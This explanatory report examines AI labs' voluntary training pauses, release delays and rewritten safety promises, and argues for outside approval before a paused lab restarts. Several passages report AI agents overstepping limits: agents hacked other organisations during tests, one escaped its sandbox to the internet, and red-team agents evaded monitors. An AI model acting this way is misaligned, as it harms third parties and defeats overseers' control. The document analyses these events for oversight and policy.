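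Nearly all of these objections are about states. A lab can refuse to build AGI forever without policing anyone, and everyone else remains free to build it, so humanity keeps the option if the refusal turns out to be wrong. That freedom limits how much danger one lab's refusal can prevent. But it also means that founders who distrust their successors' judgement can reasonably give up the option for good on much weaker evidence than a parliament or a treaty conference should require.

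## How have AI labs' pauses begun and ended?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their own work on safety grounds, though no law or agreement with rivals required them to. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and OpenAI restarted its main training runs within six weeks of each incident.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July OpenAI discovered that AI agents taking one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then brought it back under much tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scored well. OpenAI considers this one of its riskiest activities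 because it can give a very capable model access to tools and networks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made the two-week pause public on 18 August, after it had ended. By then the company had a second reason for caution, because it had announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, puts a model at the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The policy requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, so OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows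 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company "voluntarily informed" the government of its plan to delay the release, so on this account the government did not make the decision.

OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer. On 18 August it wanted more evidence from smaller runs before going ahead, and on 28 August it went ahead. It announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. If the hold on the large run began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. In August OpenAI called the run "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI interrupted the run or only started it late.

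OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how the restrictions affected the company's research. The shutdown on 20 July sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning, because every team had to rebuild its way of working. Until 6 August, what chip time Astra-class models got was used mostly to test the safety improvements.

The restrictions of 7 August worked differently, because they applied specifically to Astra. In the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while total use fell by only about 2% because researchers used most of the freed chips for other work. The figures cover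 one week and one kind of training, and OpenAI presents them as early measurements. Still, they suggest that a pause limited to one model may hardly slow a lab's research.

### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. A staff member acknowledged the alarm within three minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, it took more than two hours for someone to stop the run by hand.

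OpenAI then announced a much wider pause, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a model after training it. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

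OpenAI set two conditions for resuming: it had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and do more red-teaming, which means attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. It could fail the first condition, but the second only required it to run tests, without specifying what results would be good enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked at the time whether OpenAI would "slap a Band-Aid on this" and quickly restart training, or find the root cause.

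OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, by its own count 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). That count starts on 20 September, when the company stopped the run that had gone wrong. It decided on the wider pause afterwards, so its other models were probably idle for a few days less.

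During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used them to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and reported that its tests had found no remaining path that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This claim was more modest, and probably more accurate, than the company's assumption before the incident that the model could not reach the internet at all.

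So OpenAI did more than patch the original gap. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers have since published a record of it. That gives outsiders some evidence that the tests were serious. But according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI itself judged that the protections were now sufficient, and it expects that future models may find other gaps.

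OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). In the meantime, anyone who relied on its announcements had reason to think the pause was still in force.

### Releases held back

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October.

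In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had kept Mythos, one of its strongest models, from general release between February and June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches. Four months is far longer than any of OpenAI's training pauses that year. Holding back a release may be easier to sustain than pausing training, since the lab can keep studying and using the model. Outsiders can also check it more easily, because customers know whether they can use a model, even if they don't know why.

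### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also paused some training during the summer. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November, when Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he wrote that no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied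 with its progress on safety by January.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. It is also improving its training data and environments for the delayed model. In the meantime, it has kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

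Amodei also announced a smaller, recurring pause. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, safety and security is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research is exempt. The two kinds of research will often be hard to separate, since a better way of training a model to follow instructions, for example, would make it both safer and more useful.

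Anthropic had told investors about the delay five weeks before the essay, in a prospectus dated 26 October. A prospectus is the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct.

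The two accounts are compatible, because a company can reasonably tell investors that caution may cost them money and tell the public that it is worth the cost. But the prospectus is better evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in it carries legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches, which argues that the company uses safety announcements as publicity, concludes that "something was moved".

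The length of the delay is much harder to establish. Moving the start from 20 November to 1 January would be a delay of six weeks, and moving it from 1 November to 31 January would be a delay of 13 weeks. Both would fit the essay and the phrase "more than a month". So readers can't tell whether the delay grew between October and the end of November or Anthropic only described the same delay more precisely.

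Amodei's argument that six weeks is "substantial" depends on how close the competition is. He says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, it would lose half of that lead in six weeks. It would lose between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers.

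The effect of a pause also depends on how fast AI is progressing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did a year earlier. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the equivalent could be anywhere from about eight to eighteen weeks.

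These calculations are based on the assumption that a six-week delay in pretraining sets the whole company back six weeks, which is probably wrong. Anthropic can keep improving and selling the models it has, and it would have had to do some of the data and security work anyway. But moving more than 100 people off their usual work also sets the company back, and the effects may not show up until later. Amodei is probably right that the delay means giving up something of value, but outsiders can't calculate how much.

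Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. It is unclear how much of the rise was a response to the news, because the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

### The cases compared

| | OpenAI: two-week pause | OpenAI: largest run | OpenAI: September pause | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic: pretraining delay |
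|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | The breach, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | An agent reached the internet during training | Researchers' safety concerns | No incident; a higher safety standard |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | One very large reinforcement learning run | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Release of one model | Start of pretraining for the next model |
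| What continued | Safety tests, and some other work under new controls | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Work on less capable models | Frontier training, from 1 October | Research, safety work and product releases |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Stated condition for resuming | None in public beforehand; OpenAI later cited stronger security and wider monitoring | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Proof that the gap was closed, and more red-teaming | An acceptable balance of capability and unauthorised behaviour | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment |
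| Actual length | Two weeks | Until 28 August; 39 days if it began on 20 July | 11 days, counted from the incident | No end date at the announcement | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |
| Could an outsider check it? | No; only OpenAI's own chart of chip use | No | Not the dates; one of the flaws found is on public record | Customers can see that the model isn't available, but not why | No, though the prospectus carries legal risk |

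### Checking a pause from outside

To verify a pause in training, an outsider would need to know what the lab had planned to do, when it actually stopped and started, and what it did with its chips in between. Tech Trenches criticizes Anthropic's delay as unverifiable for this reason. Anthropic's own statements are the only evidence of the original November date, and they will be the only evidence of when pretraining begins.

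The same is true of OpenAI, which has published more about its chip use than Anthropic has about its delay, but made the measurements itself and chose what to include. In November it also began publishing its models' perplexity over time, so outsiders may eventually be able to see roughly when a stronger model appeared, but not when that model's training began or whether OpenAI had postponed it.

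A lab could make a pause verifiable without publishing its secrets by giving its training schedule to an auditor in advance. The auditor could later confirm when the run began. METR would have been a suitable auditor for Anthropic, and it was on Anthropic's premises until 29 October, three days after the prospectus described the delay as recent. But METR's published estimate was about the speed of progress, and METR had no announced role in certifying the delay.

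Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Zvi writes on thezvi that they aren't fully delivering it because they also have intellectual property to protect. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An evaluator who only had to confirm the date a pause began would need to see far less, so secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving a pause's dates unchecked.

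### What a paused lab keeps

A paused lab keeps nearly everything it needs to resume. It still has its existing models and its researchers, even if they spend a few months on security. OpenAI's chips stayed in use when it restricted Astra, and the company concluded that computing power under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Chips are expensive even when idle, so managers have a reason to find such uses quickly, and to end the pause if they can't.

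OpenAI also kept its plans. In the autumn of 2025 it set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September, nine days after restarting its largest run, it announced that by its own measurements it had met the goal. It also kept its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The summer's pauses may have made the work harder, and OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, but it didn't miss the deadline.

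After the September incident, OpenAI announced that it would never resume training the model involved. That decision resembles a refusal, but it applied only to that model, and the company could train another with the same staff, chips and methods.

Pausing helped OpenAI find and fix dangerous flaws, and the company later described the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost" (OpenAI). But the labs designed these pauses to make continued development safer. Most of what a lab does during a pause, such as strengthening its networks and improving its monitoring, prepares it to resume. A lab that meant to stay stopped would have little reason to spend months preparing secure clusters for its next training run.

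The conditions also help explain why OpenAI's pauses were short. After an incident, engineers know roughly what went wrong and can work on fixing it, so a pause that ends with a repair may last only days or weeks. Work to establish whether a model is aligned has no comparable endpoint. OpenAI held back its largest run partly to wait for evidence of alignment, and Anthropic's delay may last beyond January for the same reason. Such a condition could stop a lab for years if applied strictly, but managers who wanted to resume could interpret it generously.

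### Why the labs judged themselves

Outsiders helped to investigate what had gone wrong. After the July breach, the security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of what its models had done, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) explained that its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. But none of these organisations had any announced authority over when training could resume.

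On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

A lab has some good reasons to decide for itself when to pause and when to restart. Its engineers know its systems best, and in an emergency it needs to be able to stop at once without asking anyone. But it doesn't need the same freedom to restart, because waiting a few days while someone else checks the evidence would slow its work but rarely be dangerous. A lab could therefore keep the power to stop and give an outside body the power to approve the restart.

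The outside body would also need a clear standard. Before its September pause ended, OpenAI could have announced that training would resume only if agents failed to escape in a stated number of attempts, with METR choosing the attempts and publishing the result. Under its actual conditions, OpenAI decided how much testing was enough. Anthropic's condition is even looser, because it has promised to continue the delay until it is satisfied.

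Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic ever comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but this promise has the same weakness. Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to recognise that situation, or to stop if it did. January will be a small test. If pretraining begins on schedule, Anthropic may have met its higher standard or may have settled for a lower one because its rivals were catching up, and outsiders won't be able to tell which without a published standard.

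## Has any AI developer declined to build AGI altogether?

None of the companies that train the most capable models has declined to build AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic have each named a condition under which they would stop, and a few other developers say they are aiming for something other than AGI. The clearest refusals have come from individuals.

### OpenAI's condition

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. It thinks every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. This goes further than its position in November 2025, when it held that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without robust ways to align and control them, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Under that rule, a lab could still have built such a system as long as it didn't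 deploy it.

But the statement only ranks two outcomes, and a company that expects to build superintelligence and keep people in control doesn't think it will have to choose between them. The ranking therefore doesn't commit the company to giving up superintelligence, and the same statement calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

OpenAI wants society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it describes no procedure for society to tell the company to stop. Altman called the proposed limits "a high-level idea" and added that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

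OpenAI is more specific about evidence. It says monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, should be the main factor in deciding whether a lab may pass the first capability threshold. It also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that trend continues, a test with a fixed pass mark could stop a lab, but OpenAI's statement doesn't set one. A lab that failed could also keep everything it had already built, which might include AGI by some definitions.

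### Anthropic's condition

Amodei wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is ten words in brackets, in an essay of more than 4,000 words by WPXI's count. Anthropic would judge whether the condition had been met, since it depends on what Anthropic believes.

Amodei names no evidence that would change Anthropic's mind, and his view of risk makes it hard to imagine any. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build. On that view, an accident mostly shows that somebody should have been more careful, rather than that no amount of care is enough. After Anthropic's own models broke into other organisations' systems, the company halted some tests and paused some training for several weeks, but kept building.

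A lab can have several separate reasons to think a model is safe: the model can't cause a catastrophe, it isn't inclined to, or the lab's monitoring would catch it in time. To conclude that AI can't be built safely, Anthropic's researchers would have to find that all of these had failed and that nobody was likely to fix them. No test can establish that a fix is unlikely, and much of the evidence would have to come from more powerful models. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Amodei called the dangers of AI "an empirical question", which he thinks requires building and studying powerful systems.

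Amodei also doesn't explain what stopping would involve. Anthropic might end all its research, or it might only stop training new models and keep selling the ones it has. Anyone who wanted to continue could still cite his other two reasons for not pausing, which are the benefits of AI and the need to stop authoritarian states from building it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, because the answer would show whether he objects only to stopping alone. Zvi presumes that he objects to stopping at all.

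There is some evidence that Amodei would make a large sacrifice for safety. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first Claude, and he held it back for more safety tests. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME judged that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." But he only delayed the release, and Anthropic continued to develop Claude. He presents the company's latest voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

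### LawZero's AI without goals

In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. It is developing what it calls Scientist AI, which is supposed to understand the world without having goals of its own. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI* that agency depends on a system's means of acting, its pursuit of goals and its intelligence. LawZero wants to limit the means and the goals while making the system highly intelligent.

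The main component is a Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in three stages.

1. Software rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. If a company's website says that a dam is safe, the Predictor learns that the company made this claim on a certain date. Whether the dam is safe remains an open question. The Predictor should therefore treat people's goals and lies as things to explain, rather than as habits to copy.
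2. Training brings the Predictor's answers closer to the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating its initial beliefs on all the data. What happens after the Predictor gives an answer never affects its training. Developers of ordinary chatbots reward answers that users approve of, which can teach a model to flatter or manipulate them.
3. When somebody uses the system, separate code asks the Predictor how likely harm is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. For a probability of harm p, the log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)]. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by more than a set threshold, the code withholds it.

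A rise in risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, and a rise from one in a million to two in a million adds about 0.69. So for small risks, the rule responds to the proportional increase.

Under certain assumptions, training is provably very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors do this, and nothing in the training rewards it. For example, if a disaster required 20 independent errors, each with a one-in-ten chance, the odds against it would be 10²⁰ to one. Real errors are less independent, since one blind spot can spoil many answers, so the risk depends heavily on whether training produces errors that cluster.

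The proof concerns goals that the Predictor might develop by itself. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse of the system. The paper specifies what the text-rewriting software must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

LawZero hasn't renounced general intelligence. Fornasiere and colleagues think even understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can be separated from preferences about what happens. A Predictor with that much understanding would arguably be "generally smarter than humans", which is how OpenAI defines AGI. It would also be fairly easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list ten possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate which is most likely to increase a company's profits, carry out that action and repeat. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use the Predictor in an agentic system.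 They want people to be able to audit the code that acts, and they want the Predictor to check that code's actions for danger, but someone with a stolen copy of the Predictor could leave out the checks.

In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed C$300 million to LawZero, some of which will pay for computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from "market and government pressures", but two governments are now major funders, and Canada's AI minister describes its work as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". No one has reported that either government has asked LawZero to build agents, but a funder that wanted a national rival to OpenAI might eventually ask.

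### Microsoft, Conjecture and Cohere

In November 2025 Microsoft announced a team led by Mustafa Suleyman to build "humanist superintelligence". Outlook Business quotes him saying it would "work for, in service of, people and humanity". That describes whom the technology should serve but doesn't limit how capable it may become. Suleyman's essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) was somewhat more restrictive. He preferred systems built for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, to an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy, though Microsoft would decide for itself how much autonomy was too much.

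Microsoft was previously under a stronger restriction. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. This was probably the closest any large technology company had come to a binding commitment not to build AGI, although its purpose was commercial and the two companies could end it by agreement.

Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed an alternative to powerful models whose workings nobody understands. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, proposes building systems that reason in steps resembling a person's, so that engineers could know in advance what the systems would be unable to do. But such a system could still reason as well as a capable person on most subjects, and many people would call that AGI.

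Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has said that AGI is not its goal. Its founders have mostly explained this by saying that they want to serve customers and doubt that current methods lead to AGI. Neither is a reason to refuse to build AGI if it became feasible and customers wanted it. Cohere has also continued to develop general language models and tools for building agents with them.

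Judged by what each developer has given up, LawZero comes closest to abstaining, though it has given up agency rather than AGI.

| Developer | What it rules out | What it builds or proposes | Who judges the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence that ends human control | Increasingly capable general models | OpenAI, until the industry or society agrees on standards |
| Anthropic | Continuing once it believes AI can't be built safely | Increasingly capable general models | Anthropic |
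| LawZero | Training its Predictor to pursue goals | A general Predictor, and checks for other developers' agents | LawZero |
| Microsoft | Unbounded, highly autonomous superintelligence | Superintelligence for chosen problems | Microsoft |
| Conjecture (2023 proposal) | Powerful systems that nobody understands | Systems with predictable limits | Conjecture |
| Cohere | Nothing, though AGI is not its stated goal | General language models and agents for businesses | Cohere |

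### Why narrow products lead to general models

A company that only wants to sell narrow products still has a financial reason to build a general model. Suppose training a general model costs 100 and adapting it to each product costs 2, while training a separate narrow model for each product costs 15. (These numbers are invented.) For n products, the general approach costs 100 + 2n and the narrow approach costs 15n, so the general approach is cheaper from the eighth product onwards. If the company can start from a general model that someone else has released for free, the general approach is cheaper from the first product.

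Once several products share a model, the company has a reason to keep making that model more general. If the product that reads contracts keeps getting dates wrong, engineers can write a fix for that product alone, or they can improve the shared model and perhaps help the other seven products too. Customers also ask for products that can do longer tasks with less supervision, as they did with the imaginary company's coding agents, so the model becomes more autonomous and better at long-range planning as well as more general.

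A lab that wanted to prevent this would have to leave out at least one of those three.

Leaving out breadth is probably the most stable limit. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, can't read contracts, and ordinary improvements to its predictions won't change that. Outsiders could check such a limit fairly easily by looking at the training data and testing the model on other subjects. But the lab would have to build a new system for each subject and give up the savings from using one system for all of them.

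LawZero's design keeps broad capability but leaves out autonomy. The lab therefore can't train its Predictor by rewarding it for completing tasks in the world, which is how other labs teach their models to act as agents. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems limited to giving answers will lose out to agents, because agents can act without waiting for a person and can learn better by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to do. LawZero replies that a Predictor would still be useful for science and for checking other developers' agents. That may be right, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether a Predictor can perform competitively depends on premises separate from their safety argument.

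A lab could instead leave out long-range planning, for example by having the system forget everything after an hour's work. But customers could get around this with a program that divides a six-month project into one-hour tasks and passes notes from each task to the next. The limit would have to apply to everything built around the model, and a lab that sells access to its model doesn't control all of that.

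### People who refuse

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared Germany would build one first. He left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its attempt. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled why others who had doubts stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

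His departure didn't stop the bomb, which the project tested successfully about seven months later. It was also unlikely to persuade his colleagues, because security officials suspected him of spying and he agreed not to tell them why he was leaving. AI companies have also discouraged people from explaining why they left. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

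Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, spoke publicly about an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. A month later, Bengio (2026) quoted him in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* and urged others to leave too. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue his own research. He also writes, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, that would rule out his own Predictor, since LawZero's proof is meant to show that the risk is small, not zero.

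Bengio has an interest in people leaving frontier labs, because he wants some of them to join LawZero. But he grants that there are good reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. Another reason to stay is that the people most likely to resign over safety are also the most likely to object to a dangerous decision. If they all leave, the lab may become less cautious, and it can usually hire other researchers to do their work.

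Resignations may have more effect on recruitment. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic for its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies become much more interested in the same practices after a few people do. If so, researchers who leave a lab and say why should also be able to influence it, especially if several give the same reason. Zvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, but someone who resigns has less reason to flatter an employer.

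Rotblat later studied the medical effects of radiation, campaigned against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He never returned to weapons work in the 60 years before he died. He could keep refusing for that long because the decision was always his, whereas the head of an AI company who refuses to build AGI will eventually leave that decision to a successor.

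## Why do companies' promises to hold back get rewritten?

A founder can put a refusal in writing so that successors inherit it, but written promises can fail even without a change of leadership. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It had made that promise less than two and a half years earlier, and Amodei ran the company on both dates. Economists have a general explanation, called time inconsistency, for why people abandon their own plans. The plan that looks best when someone makes it may not be the one they prefer when the time comes to carry it out, even if their values stay the same and they have learned nothing new.

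### The flood plain and the lab

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government doesn't want houses built there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build somewhere else. But they can see that once the houses are up, the government would rather protect them than let them flood. So they build, and the government pays, ending up with the outcome it wanted to avoid even though it made a sensible choice at every step.

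The mathematics is short. Let S be the value of the outcome to society, π₂ the government's later policy, and x₁ and x₂ what people do early and late. A government that waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

By then x₁ is in the past, so the government ignores it. A government that could fix its whole plan at the start would add a term for the way people's expectations of π₂ affect what they do early:

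(∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The two choices agree only if this term is zero. On the flood plain it is large, because people decide whether to build based on whether they expect levees. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government takes the whole future into account, so short-sightedness isn't the problem. But nothing makes a later government consider how expectations of its policy affected people's earlier decisions.

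A lab that promises to stop before building a dangerous model has the same problem. As in the toxin puzzle, it gains the trust of researchers and regulators long before it has to keep its word. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that their trust is worth 10 to the lab, that stopping would lose it 100, and that the founders see a 5% chance of ever having to stop. The expected loss is 5, less than the 10 the lab gains, so the promise is worth making. Some years later the dangerous model is nearly finished, but its safeguards aren't ready. Keeping the promise now means a certain loss of 100, and the researchers joined long ago. If breaking it would lose the lab 30 in reputation, the managers save 70 by breaking it.

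The lab may have been sincere when it made the promise. But if the researchers and regulators work all this out at the start, they won't trust the promise, and the lab won't get the 10 either.

Companies also rewrite promises because they have learned something, which can be reasonable. One way to check whether that is the reason is to imagine describing the later situation to the people who made the promise, on the day they made it. If they would have said it was exactly the situation they had in mind, learning doesn't explain the change.

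### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would need the stricter protections of level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

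Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its protections. The company's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. At worst, a model would pass the warning point just after one test and grow almost fourfold before the next. The danger level would then still be about 1.5 times the model's effective compute. If a test gave the warning before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training.

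Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote on how to measure risk, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments.

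However, Anthropic judged its own test results and could write new tests and carry on if it found a warning too cautious. The board could also change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps govern the company.

### The smaller changes

Anthropic revised the policy three times before it removed the promise. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between routine tests to six months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had run its latest tests three days late, and argues that the longer interval avoids rushed work. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict capabilities precisely enough to tell whether a model was within it. A model that passed the self-copying tests would no longer automatically trigger stricter protections.

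In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. That month it also applied level 3 protections to a model for the first time.

Anthropic gave reasons for every change, and some are convincing. It also added requirements, including a new threshold for models that speed up AI research. But the policy's summary barely reflected these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the February 2026 rewrite, still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

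### The rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations for the industry.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key wording | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends to the industry | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |
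| When Anthropic must hold back | Whenever its models outrun its safeguards | When it has a clear lead, or when all its serious competitors have strong safeguards | As in version 3.0 |
| If a careless rival keeps going | Anthropic still pauses, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay | No promise to delay, but Anthropic stays free to |

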